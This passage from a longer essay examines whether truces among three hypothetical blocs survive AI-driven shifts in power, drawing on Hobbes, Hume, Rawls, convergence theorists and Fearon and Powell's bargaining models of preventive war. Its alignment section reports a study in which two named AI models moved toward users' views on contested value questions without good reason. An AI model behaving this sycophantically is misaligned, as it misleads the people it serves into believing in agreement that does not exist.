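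In his ninth law of nature, Hobbes argues that even if nature has made people unequal, they must treat one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This fallback argument relies on people's pride rather than on their equal strength. But the stronger side has to concede equality only if it needs the weaker side's agreement, and it may not need that agreement once it can impose terms.

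### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), described what happens when the premise fails completely. He thought rules of justice, such as those of property, exist only because they are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property, and after a shipwreck nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever floats.

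Hume then imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would not "lie under any restraint of justice" toward them. They would have no rights or property against us, and would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. He says justice would be useless here because using such secure power never causes any inconvenience.

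The obvious objection is that the exercise of this power causes the creatures a great deal of inconvenience. Rules protecting their property would be very useful to them, so Hume can call justice useless only by ignoring their interests. He can reply that he is explaining where rules of justice come from, and that the strong would have had no reason to set them up. This is plausible as a prediction, but it does not show that the creatures have no claim to justice.

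Hume's examples also suggest that gentleness is weak protection. He says that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" that the relation was of this kind, and that Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His example of women is more hopeful. He believed that men acting together could keep women in subjection everywhere by force, but that women could commonly break up the men's alliance through their ties with individual men. A weak group may be safer if it has friends inside the strong one, as C would if many of its emigrants lived in A.

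### What the truce offers C and B

C has a small army, so it is not quite as powerless as Hume's creatures, but it cannot do enough damage to deter either bloc. Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta, was in the same position when Athens demanded its submission in 416 BC. Hobbes knew of this case, having published an English translation of Thucydides' history of the war in 1629. According to Thucydides, the Athenian envoys said that justice is at issue only between parties with equal power to compel. The Melians hoped that Sparta, Athens's strong rival, would protect them, but its help never came, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

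A close balance can still make C worth protecting. Hobbes observes in Part II that between small forces, a small addition to either side can decide a war. Suppose A has a strength of 100, B has 98 and C has 3. An alliance with C would put B ahead, so A and B each have reason to keep C out of the other's hands, though either might do so by taking C first. If A's strength rises to 200, C can lose this protection without becoming weaker itself, because it no longer affects the result and B is too weak to defend it.

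Gauthier's theory offers C little more. It forbids parties to gain by making others worse off, but only as a condition of cooperating with them, and Gauthier accepts that those with nothing to contribute fall outside a morality of mutual benefit. C can sell some food, but if A can grow the same food more cheaply, C may lose its place in the bargain.

B has more to offer, so A might still have reasons for restraint after it stopped fearing B. A might want B's trade, or think an occupation too expensive. These interests could keep A from invading, but they would not stop it from demanding new terms. A could tell B to open its schools to A's teachers or lose access to A's markets, and B would probably have to give in.

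At that point, Hobbes would advise B to submit. He recognizes two ways of acquiring sovereign power, agreement and conquest. In conquest, the victor spares the defeated in return for their obedience. Hobbes considers a promise made in fear binding, so B would owe that obedience. Submission would bring peace, but Hobbes also gives the sovereign authority over public worship and over which doctrines may be taught. B would therefore have peace without the protection for its faith that it signed the framework to secure.

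C could refuse to submit, since Hobbes holds that nobody can give up the right to resist an attack on his life. But if no valid covenant binds A, A does C no injustice, by Hobbes's definition, in attacking.

### How Gray differs from Hobbes

Gray says it is better "to step back from Kant to Hobbes", but as Bacon argues, Gray adds to Hobbes's account, including a wider range of motives. Hobbes knows that some people keep their word out of pride in not needing to break it, but he thinks they are too rare to rely on. He says that before there is a government, only the fear of God can strengthen a covenant of peace against temptation. That fear might hold B's people to an oath even if B pulled ahead of A, but many of A's people may not share it. Gray can count on pride and piety along with the other motives he allows.

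The terms differ too. Hobbes's laws of nature require those making peace to claim no right that they would deny to the others, and to take disputes to a judge with no stake in the outcome. These rules are fair among equals and would suit the ban on force between A and B. But they would not stop A and B from agreeing to ignore what each does to its own dissenters, a deal that Gray's universal minimum rules out.

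That minimum also covers people whom nobody has reason to fear, such as C's farmers or a heretic in B. Hobbes could object to A crushing C only if doing so put A's own safety at risk.

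## Overlapping consensus and other principled agreements

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted an agreement that would protect weak groups even when nobody had reason to fear them. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argued that people with opposed religions and philosophies can each have moral reasons to support the same political principles. He reused much of the argument in *Political Liberalism*. He left open whether Hobbes was right that people in Civil War England had no common ground except self-interest. He thought citizens of modern democracies have more common ground because three centuries of constitutional practice have given them some attachment to democratic ideals.

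### Reasonable pluralism

Rawls expects people who think freely and well to go on holding different *comprehensive doctrines*, his term for worldviews that cover what is valuable in life as well as politics. He attributes this to what he calls the burdens of judgment, which can divide people who are neither stupid nor selfish. The evidence on hard questions is mixed, people who agree on the evidence weigh it differently, and life in a monastery teaches a person to care about different things than life in a shipyard does.

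Rawls thinks such disagreement is permanent under free institutions. He argues that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a society united around one doctrine, even a liberal one. Kant's ideal of autonomy and Mill's ideal of individuality are also views about how to live, and many citizens don't share them. Bloc A therefore can't offer its love of individual choice as the common basis for the framework, any more than Bloc B can offer its faith.

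Reasonable pluralism asks less of believers than Gray's value pluralism does. Gray holds that conflicting ways of life embody different genuine goods. Rawls claims only that sensible people will disagree. B's believers can accept this while thinking everyone outside the faith is mistaken. They would still have to admit that a person can miss the truth without being wicked or foolish, which some faiths deny.

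Rawls wants the shared principles to be *political*, meaning that they apply to a society's main institutions, don't presuppose any one doctrine, and start from ideas already present in a democracy's public culture, such as the idea of society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens.

### The reasonable and the rational

A *rational* party, in Rawls's terms, chooses effective means to its own ends, which may be unselfish, as when a father works two jobs for his children. A *reasonable* party offers others fair terms and keeps them if the others do. It also accepts that the burdens of judgment limit what it may impose on people who disagree with it. Suppose A becomes stronger than B and C and proposes that free exit should bind them but not A. Given A's strength, the proposal might be rational, but it is unreasonable because A would never accept the same kind of proposal from B.

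Gauthier tried to show that people who care only about their own payoffs have reason to deal fairly. Rawls thinks nobody can derive the reasonable from the rational in this way, and treats it as a separate moral capacity. This means giving up on persuading Hobbes's Foole, but the motive Rawls relies on need not weaken as a party grows stronger, provided people have it.

### One rule and three worldviews

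Rawls argues that people who disagree about nearly everything can have moral reasons for the same principle, just as different premises can imply the same theorem. His model case has three views: a religion whose account of faith leads to toleration, the liberal moral philosophy of Kant or Mill, and a view that supports the principles for the sake of political values alone, without any wider doctrine behind them.

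The rule of free exit shows how this could work for A, B and C. Suppose B's theology teaches that God values only worship freely given, so keeping a doubter in the community does nothing for his soul. Suppose also that C, like the Amish, baptizes only people old enough to choose, and that its elders think a vow means little if the person could not have refused to make it.

| | Effect of free exit on its interests | Moral reason to support it |
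|---|---|---|
| **A** | Gains emigrants from B and C | People should choose how to live |
| **B** | Loses members | Forced worship is worthless to God |
| **C** | Could empty out | A vow counts only if one could refuse |

B and C have an interest in closing the gate but a moral reason to leave it open. If either keeps it open when nobody could force it to, it is probably acting on principle. An observer can learn much less from A's behaviour, because A's interest and principle both favour the rule.

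Shared support for a rule can hide disagreement about what it means. A might think that free exit requires schools in B to teach children about life elsewhere, while B might think it only requires letting people leave. Rawls writes that an agreement on principles is worthless unless the parties also agree on how to inquire and weigh evidence when they apply them. He proposes that citizens rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. For the rule against tampering, A and B would need agreed ways to inspect the enforcement system and to decide whether an odd result was sabotage or a bug.

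### How the consensus differs from a truce

In *Political Liberalism* (pp. 147–148), Rawls answers the charge that an overlapping consensus is only a truce. He describes a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. A prudent negotiator makes sure that neither state would gain by breaking the treaty, and that both know this. Each state has an interest in keeping to the terms, partly to protect its reputation for honoring treaties.

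Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a truce. Parties to a truce agree to obey certain authorities or follow certain arrangements. In an overlapping consensus, people agree on a moral conception of justice, which includes a view of citizens as free and equal and an account of the virtues that cooperation needs. Each group accepts this conception for moral reasons that its own doctrine supplies. Rawls argues that people will therefore keep supporting its principles after the balance of power shifts.

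He turns the point about power into a test of whether a group would still support the principles if its own view became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed, because both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so only until one side could win. The version of B whose God values only free worship would pass the test on free exit. If B's clergy taught instead that rulers must save souls by force, B would fail, even if it had faithfully kept the rule while it was weak.

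Rawls suspects that some respectable secular views, such as utilitarianism, also fail the test. Suppose that each of A's 500 million people would gain one unit of welfare from taking the land of C's 50,000 people, each of whom would lose 1,000 units. A would gain 500 million units and C would lose 50 million, so a utilitarian who looks only at the total would take the land. Rawls hopes that utilitarians will support firm rights indirectly, as the best means to welfare in the long run. Such a utilitarian might pass the test, but only as long as firm rights were in fact the best means to long-run welfare.

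Rawls says that support for the consensus will survive a shift in power so long as people affirm their views and do not revise them. A faith that grows less tolerant as its followers grow stronger could therefore pass his test in theory but still withdraw its support. He also assumes that power will move among groups that belong to the consensus, and he worries little about intolerant sects while they are small and likely to stay small. Capable AI makes this assumption less safe, because a small group with the best systems might become powerful without first winning many followers.

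Young argues in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* that people must hold the political principles at least as firmly as the most valued parts of their own doctrines. Suppose B values free worship but values saving souls more, and believes that pressure sometimes works. While B is weak, it can't pressure anyone, so the two values never conflict. Once B is strong, it may conclude that it ought to stop supporting free exit. Young's requirement is slightly too strict, since a belief about the nature of God may never bear on politics, but it seems right for any belief that power would let people impose on others. Rawls replies that political values normally outweigh the values that conflict with them, and concedes that some people may still leave the consensus.

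Rawls calls his aim *stability for the right reasons*. Young explains that an order has this stability when people support its rules because they want to act justly, a desire they normally acquire by growing up under just institutions. Sanctions alone could never produce this kind of stability. Sparta, for example, was stable for three centuries, but the helots obeyed out of fear. The term covers both how firmly an order holds and why people support it. Someone who cares only about firmness may prefer a well-designed truce, and some political theorists argue that self-interest can keep a democracy stable even as power shifts. Rawls expected some truces to grow into consensus.

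### Equal respect and convergence

Other philosophers have looked for a principled basis that does not need all of Rawls's theory. Charles Larmore starts from what people owe one another when they use force. In passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, he argues that anyone who secures obedience "solely by the threat of force" treats other people merely as means. Threats work through fear and bypass a person's ability to think about reasons. To respect that ability, those who impose a rule must be able to justify it to the people it binds as well as to themselves.

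For Larmore, the duty of respect is the reason for seeking agreement, so it does not depend on agreement. It protects C as fully as B, because C's farmers can think about reasons whether or not they have an army. But it applies to coercion, and the encyclopedia points out that many important political decisions, such as which forms of marriage to recognize, may coerce nobody. If A drew away C's young people with very persuasive AI companions, A could say that it had forced no one. Larmore's principle would have to be extended to cover manipulation, which also bypasses a person's judgement.

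Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend a looser view called *convergence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* defines a coercive law as publicly justified, on both this view and the rival consensus view, if and only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. The consensus view requires reasons that everyone can share, while convergence allows each person's reason to be different, including religious reasons. Rawls combined the two by having citizens work out the principles from shared ideas and then leaving each of them to fit those principles to a private doctrine.

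Vallier requires only that a reason be *intelligible*, meaning that other people can see it as a good reason by the standards of the person who holds it. A's citizens can think B's scriptures false and still see why someone who accepts them would support free exit. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* acknowledges that most political liberals insist on shared reasons. But the convergence view may appeal more to critics who are sympathetic to religion, and it would be easier to explain to B.

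This openness also allows religious reasons to count against a rule. Suppose all three parties have sufficient reason to accept the ban on force and the rule against tampering, but C's elders sincerely believe that leaving the community gravely wrongs one's parents. Free exit then has no public justification, and only the other two rules remain. The C teenager who wants to leave might object that she is a member of the public too. The force of her objection depends largely on whether the formula counts communities or individual people, and Gaus and Vallier count people.

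Convergence can also come close to a truce. The encyclopedia illustrates convergence with a trade of apples for bananas, in which each person has a private reason to swap. Such a trade requires no principles. The encyclopedia adds that some intelligible reasons cannot justify a law because they concern only a person's own benefit. Whether a convergence agreement would outlast a change in power depends on whether each party *i* would still have its reason *Rᵢ* once it was stronger. For example, a stronger B would keep its belief about free worship but lose its fear of A's missiles.

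### A consensus among states

Rawls designed the overlapping consensus for the citizens of one democracy, but A and B are blocs with no common constitution and perhaps little common political culture. In a footnote to the 1987 article, Rawls calls relations between states one of the most important cases to which his approach might extend. He agrees with Kant that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or torn by constant civil strife, so he looks instead for principles to govern a confederation.

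Rawls worked out the extension in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he argues that liberal peoples should accept nonliberal peoples as equals if they are *decent*. A decent people has no aggressive aims. It secures basic human rights, including life, personal property, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Its law follows an idea of justice that its judges and officials sincerely believe in, and its government consults society's groups and answers their dissent. Rawls also expects it to let its members emigrate. His invented example is Kazanistan, a Muslim country where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other religions can practise without fear.

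In Rawls's account, liberal and decent peoples can endorse the same short list of principles for different reasons. The principles require them to keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence or to stop grave abuses, honour human rights, and help peoples too poor to sustain decent institutions. B could well qualify as a decent people. If it did, A would have to stop trying to make B liberal, and should not even offer it subsidies as an incentive to change. The list overlaps a good deal with the three-party framework. Both limit the use of force, and Rawls also wants emigration allowed, but his list doesn't mention protecting an enforcement system.

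This has the same structure as an overlapping consensus, and in *The Law of Peoples* Rawls again distinguishes stability for the right reasons from stability based on a balance of forces. But the parties agree on much less than he asks of citizens, because their agreement leaves out equal liberty and democratic government. Critics such as Kok-Chor Tan object that Rawls tolerates illiberal governments at the expense of dissenters who live under them. Free exit would help those dissenters if they could afford to leave and had somewhere to go.

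Kazanistan is also imaginary, so it shows at most that such a consensus is conceivable. Real states have often signed the same principles for different purposes. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered both the security of frontiers and respect for human rights. The Soviet government wanted recognition of the frontiers, and within two years it was arresting citizens who monitored its compliance with the human rights provisions. A signature is also certain to commit only the government that signs. Even if B's present rulers believe in the principles, their successors may not, whereas a belief held by most of B's people would be harder to reverse.

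### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls does not claim that everyone can join an overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he describes people who see politics as "a relentless struggle to win the world for the whole truth", and he says his theory "does not engage those who think this way".

Critics find this circular. If reasonable people are by definition willing to cooperate on fair terms with others whom they regard as free and equal, it is unsurprising that they can agree on liberal principles. Anyone who rejects the principles counts as unreasonable, and the theory does not require that person's agreement. B's theologians could likewise define a reasonable person as one who honours God and claim a consensus on their own law.

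The reply is that the definition leaves open whether reasonable people can agree on principles. A Catholic, a Muslim and a utilitarian may all want fair terms and still find that no single set of principles fits what each of them believes, as Rawls fears in the utilitarian's case. Jonathan Quong, a leading defender of Rawls, accepts that the theory addresses people who already share its basic commitments. On his view, it aims to show that those commitments are coherent, not to convert anyone. Unreasonable people are excluded only in the sense that they have no veto over the principles, and they keep their basic rights.

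This reply is fairly good within an established democracy, as long as reasonable people are a large majority. Young notes that Rawls's argument for stability relies on such a majority. The reply is much less useful between A and B. A democracy can outvote an unreasonable sect, but an unreasonable B would still have half the power in the world, and A would have to live with it. A would be right to keep to its own principles in dealing with B, but for B the agreement would only be a truce.

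### Overlapping consensus and AI alignment

The idea had entered the debate on AI alignment by 2020, when Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* which values AI systems should follow when people disagree about value. He argued that finding the true moral theory would not settle the question, because researchers could not persuade everyone else of it by evidence and argument alone, and building it into powerful machines could become a form of domination. He proposed looking instead for fair principles that people could endorse for their own reasons. Such an agreement would cover only how AI should behave, so it does not rely on the assumption, which Leibo and colleagues reject, that ideal reasoners would converge on one ethics.

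One of Gabriel's candidates was a global overlapping consensus on human rights. Some people support these rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights promote welfare. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Gabriel thought each society's own principles would not be enough, since some societies endorse oppressive practices, decent groups still come into conflict, and a technology that operates globally may be hard to divide by country.

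Gabriel acknowledged that most people accept rights against violence, but that these rights give an AI system little guidance about what to do. Rights to food or health care would give more guidance but have less support. He also discussed a 2019 survey in which Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents on AI ethics. They found that the documents converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but differed greatly in what they meant by these words. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". A true consensus would have to include many cultures, give concrete guidance and keep people's support once they had seen it in practice.

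His later work puts more weight on how people reach principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) criticizes the popular aim of making AI helpful, honest and harmless because it gives too little guidance where several parties have claims and offers no adequate justification to those AI affects. Gabriel proposes aligning AI with principles produced by fair processes. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* (Gabriel and Franklin, June 2026) suggests that impartial deliberation could identify such principles. A fair process can produce an answer where no consensus yet exists, but the parties then have to agree on what makes a process fair, and A might want one vote per person while B wants one vote per bloc.

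In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) return to overlapping consensus to address a narrower problem, the likely dispute over whether AI systems are conscious. They argue that deliberation may let people discover or construct agreement on policies while still disagreeing about consciousness. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot can suffer and someone who thinks cruelty to lifelike machines makes their users more callous could both support a rule against products designed to be abused. Where no such agreement exists, Bales and Gabriel would accept compromises that give every party something. They warn that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, which is a serious drawback if AI capabilities keep improving at their 2026 pace.

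People may find it easier to agree on particular cases than on principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) builds on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. It proposes that members of the public choose principles for an AI system and that a language model then generate hard cases from them. Where people who chose different principles give the same answer, the system can treat the case as a fixed point and reason from it by analogy. In the case of free exit, citizens of A and B might agree that a community may not confiscate a departing woman's savings, but disagree about whether it may ask her to wait a month. A list of such cases would be more precise than the general rule of free exit, but it might not cover the situations that matter most after a large shift in power, because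 nobody has seen them yet.

If people use AI to deliberate, the models' habits will affect whether the resulting consensus is real. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to pressure on contested questions of value. Both models tended to move toward the user's view and seldom gave a good reason for doing so. The test was small (298 cases) and newer models have replaced both, but an assistant that agrees with one side's negotiators and then with the other's could leave both sides believing they had reached a consensus when they had not. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the later Rawls in support of keeping disagreement visible. His work supports this only loosely, since he wanted citizens to set their deepest disagreements aside when they justify basic laws to one another.

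Rawls's political idea of a person rests on two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the possibility of AI systems with both powers would raise the question of whether they are persons and create difficulties for political liberalism. If some systems did qualify, A, B and C would owe them a justification too, and an agreement among only those three would leave them out.

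## What a shift in power does to a truce

Rawls expected a truce to last only as long as the balance of power behind it. Political scientists who study war as a failure of bargaining have made this claim more precise. Their version is in one respect more pessimistic, because a truce can collapse before the balance has shifted, and the side that breaks it may be the one about to weaken.

### The feared peace

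War is puzzling if leaders are rational, because it destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 1, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each of them. Each then expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4. The political scientist James Fearon identified two main reasons why rational leaders might still miss such a split in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). They may have an incentive to hide or lie about their strength or resolve. Or they may know everything that matters but be unable to rely on each other to keep the bargain. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit all sides but fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

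Suppose A is gaining power relative to B. A would like to promise B that today's terms will stand, because the promise would avert a war. But once A is stronger, it can demand more, and B will have to give way because fighting would bring it even less. B can foresee this, and if its prospects are bad enough, it does better to attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, so B could have a motive to attack without expecting an invasion. In his example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have controlled enough oil to gain strong leverage over a country that relied on oil. The equivalent fear for B is that A will politely demand, some years from now, that B open its schools to A's teachers.

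B also need not think badly of A. In Fearon's account, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and want to avoid the costs of war. The problem is the position A will be in once power shifts, so assurances about A's present intentions don't remove it.

German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's army was growing too fast for them. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the First World War, because the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war. Fearon also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is hard to assess, since a government that starts a war usually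 has reason to call it preventive.

### Two periods

Fearon's model has infinitely many periods, but a two-period version has the same logic and needs only arithmetic. In each period, A and B divide something worth 1, such as control over the territory, trade and schools they dispute. B is the declining side. It would win a war in the first period with probability *pH* and in the second with a lower probability, *pL*. The winner takes everything from then on. A war causes a one-time loss of *cA* to A and *cB* to B.

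If B attacks now, it has a chance *pH* of taking the prize in both periods, so it expects 2*pH* − *cB*.

If B waits, the most A can give it in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period A could get 1 − *pL* − *cA* by fighting, and will not settle for less. That leaves at most *pL* + *cA* for B, so waiting is worth at most 1 + *pL* + *cA*. B therefore attacks if

2*pH* − *pL* − (*cA* + *cB*) > 1

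Suppose B would almost certainly win today, with *pH* at 0.9, and a war costs each side 0.1.

| | B's chance falls to 0.7 | B's chance falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **B's payoff from attacking now** | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| **The most B can get by waiting** | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| **Left side of the condition** | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| **Result** | Peace is possible | War |

Peace in the first case is possible but not certain, and it requires a large concession from A. B needs at least 1.7 in total and can get no more than 0.8 of it later, so A has to hand over at least 0.9 of the prize now. The 0.8 assumes that B keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting in the second period. If A kept that saving, B would get only 0.6 in the second period and 1.6 altogether, even if A handed over the whole prize now, and B would attack. So even a modest decline can end a truce if B expects A to bargain hard once A is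 ahead.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one general condition covers this case and several others, including coups, civil wars and first-strike advantages. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows, within a single period, by more than the surplus from peace. In the example, the two prizes total 2. B could secure 1.7 by fighting now and A could secure 0.1, so the surplus is 0.2, which is the cost of a war. If B's chance of winning falls to 0.7, the amount A can secure rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the surplus covers this gain of 0.1. If B's chance falls to 0.3, the amount rises to 0.6, a gain of 0.5, which is much more than the surplus.

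The speed of a shift therefore matters as much as its size. Britain lost its lead over the United States across several decades and adjusted through a series of concessions. In 1901, for example, it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. Each concession was small enough to accept. If AI shifted the same amount of power within two years, A might have to compensate B for all of it at once and might not have enough to give.

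### A longer future

Fearon and Powell work with an endless series of periods, and neither gives the result for a fixed number *n*. Extending the two-period example is straightforward if the whole shift comes after the first period and each side pays the cost of war only once. By attacking, B expects *n*·*pH* − *cB*. By waiting, it gets at most 1 in the first period and (*n* − 1)·*pL* + *cA* in all the others together. It attacks if

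*n*·*pH* − (*n* − 1)·*pL* − 1 > *cA* + *cB*

Suppose A and B are equal today, B's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and a war again costs each side 0.1. With two periods at stake, the left side is −0.3, which is below the total cost of 0.2, so peace is possible. With ten periods it is 1.3, and B attacks. B attacks whenever five or more periods are at stake, because the most A can offer is complete control for one period, while B loses 0.2 in every period after that.

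By the same condition, war is unavoidable if B's chances fall by more than (1 − *pH* + *cA* + *cB*) / (*n* − 1), which here is 0.7 / (*n* − 1).

| Periods at stake | Fall in B's chance of winning that ends the truce |
|---|---|
| 2 | None (B would have to lose 0.70 and has only 0.50) |
| 5 | More than 0.175 |
| 10 | More than 0.078 |
| 50 | More than 0.014 |
| 100 | More than 0.007 |

Fearon's endless version has the same implication. A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand in every period, and B attacks if *δp₂* − *p₁* > *cB*(1 − *δ*)². Here *p₁* and *p₂* are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, *cB* is B's cost of war, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now. If *δ* is 0.9 and *cB* is 0.1, the right side is only 0.001. If A's chances rise from 0.5 to 0.7, the left side is 0.13, so B attacks.

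Lock-in makes *n* large. Suppose A's lead will take two years to arrive, and B expects the terms A then imposes to last two centuries. That is a hundred two-year periods, so B would have reason to attack over a fall of less than one percentage point. A short truce can therefore survive a shift that would destroy a long one, unless something outside the two blocs can hold A to the original terms.

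A threshold below one percentage point is absurd if taken literally, since governments do not go to war over changes they could not measure. Much of the problem comes from assuming that war destroys the same amount however long the future is. Powell points out that such a loss becomes negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. He prefers to assume that war destroys a share *d* of all present and future benefits. Then, even with an endless future that counts almost as much as the present, the fall has to exceed *d* / (1 − *d*) to break the truce. If war permanently destroys a fifth of everything, the threshold is 0.25, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 never breaks the truce. If war destroys half, the threshold is 1, and no fall is large enough.

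Much then depends on how long the damage from a war would last. A nuclear exchange could ruin both blocs for generations. A campaign of cyberattacks and strikes on data centers might do severe damage at the time but be hardly noticeable thirty years later, especially if AI helped the winner rebuild. The fixed-cost version fits the second kind of war better, and an AI race might make that kind more tempting.

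The model's result also depends on assuming that each bloc acts as one person who knows both sides' strength, sees the shift coming and cares only about average payoffs. A cautious B might accept a poor peace rather than gamble on a war that could destroy it. But Powell also shows that a ruling group may start a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in office. B's clergy might prefer a war to a peace in which free exit slowly empties their congregations, even if most of B's people would not.

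A truce can also fail when power isn't shifting. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. Suppose A and B are equal and each spends 0.05 per period on deterring the other, so that an even split leaves each with 0.45. Over ten periods the truce is worth 4.5 to each side. If a war costs each side 0.4, fighting gives each an even chance of winning 10 with no further need for arms, which is worth 5 minus 0.4, or 4.6. Over two periods the truce would be worth more than war, 0.9 compared with 0.6.

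Some evidence suggests that people behave as the bargaining models predict. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2022) reports an experiment in which a rising player made an offer in each of two stages, and a declining player could accept or fight. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could commit to a later offer. Communication and repeated play also reduced fighting. The effect of communication is mildly encouraging, because in the strict model an unenforceable promise should change nothing. But B could lose its way of life by trusting the wrong party, while the players risked only a little money.

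### Giving power away

Fearon notes that the rising side can give away or limit the source of its new strength, a remedy that requires no trust in anyone's character. In the two-period example, A could share enough chips and models that B's chance of winning would fall only to 0.7 instead of 0.3. A would gain from this if the alternative was a war it would probably lose. The transfer has to be reliable, because B would be no better off with chips that A could switch off remotely.

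A could instead promise to limit its military use of AI, but B would have to check that A kept the promise. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, though they disagree about much else. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that military and civilian uses of AI are deeply mixed and often work identically, so inspectors would need access to each side's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and make military systems recognizable, for example through distinct hardware. This would help B know what A had built but would not stop A from building it.

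Concessions can also make the problem worse when the thing conceded is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The islands mattered little in themselves, but according to Fearon the Finns feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A demand that B close its largest data center would put B in the same position, since B might accept losing the building but not the resulting loss of bargaining power.

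C has particular reason to worry about these remedies. Fearon compares them to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire had caused tension, which Russia, Prussia and Austria relieved in 1772 by each taking a piece of Poland. If A needed something to offer B in the first period, C would be an obvious thing to offer.

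### Self-enforcing democracy

Democracies look like a counterexample, since their parties gain and lose power every few years and the losers usually accept the result. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, uses this fact to argue, against Rawls, that a truce as Rawls defines it can survive changes in who holds power.

The argument relies on models of a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that every party has an interest in keeping even without outside enforcement. Basu takes four conditions for such an agreement from the political scientists Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast. The agreement must set out citizens' rights and limit what the government may do. Citizens must expect to be better off under it in the long run than without it. They must be willing to defend it against leaders who break it, even when the victims are their opponents. And they must coordinate, because each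 will risk resisting only if she expects others to join her.

Suppose a party values each term in government at 6 and each term in opposition at 3, and wins half the elections, so it averages 4.5 per term. Seizing power for good would be worth 8 per term, but if the attempt failed, the party's leaders would go to prison and it would get nothing. If the party expects most citizens to resist, the attempt might have a 10% chance of success and be worth 0.8 on average, so the party does better by accepting defeat. If it expects most citizens to stay at home, the chance might be 90% and the attempt worth 7.2, so it does better by seizing power.

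In March 1920, Germans defended the Weimar Republic by refusing to cooperate with a coup. Rebel troops had occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on the rebels, and the government fled. But workers went on a general strike, many senior officials refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after about four days. Many of the strikers were defending their own wages and unions, which gave them enough reason to resist the coup.

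Basu also claims that self-interest can produce much of the conduct Rawls credits to moral principle. If I want you to defend my rights when the government attacks them, I have reason to defend yours now. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz had earlier argued, partly from historical examples, that well-designed institutions give people enough incentive to keep a democracy stable, and concluded that stability does not require reasonableness in Rawls's sense. Basu thinks self-interested citizens will act much as reasonable ones do anyway, by compromising, accepting losses and respecting their opponents' rights.

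This is a strong reply to Rawls on democracy, but it doesn't show that a given country's agreement will go on meeting the four conditions. A self-enforcing agreement is by definition one that all the important groups have reason to keep, so it follows that they keep it when one of them wins an election. Basu acknowledges this limit and says that unforeseen events can remove people's incentive to cooperate. Even then, the agreement may survive if enough people expect each other to uphold it. A democracy based on self-interest is therefore sturdier than Rawls supposed, but he was right that it depends on circumstances.

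### Power inside and outside the pact

Basu also limits the argument in a way that matters more for A and B, by rejecting Rawls's comparison with a treaty between two states. Basu's reason is that "power" means different things within a democracy and between states. The constitution gives a prime minister power, limits it and takes it away after a lost election, and everyone who accepted the constitution knew that the office would change hands. Two states that sign a treaty create no government over themselves, and their strength grows and shrinks for reasons the treaty doesn't control.

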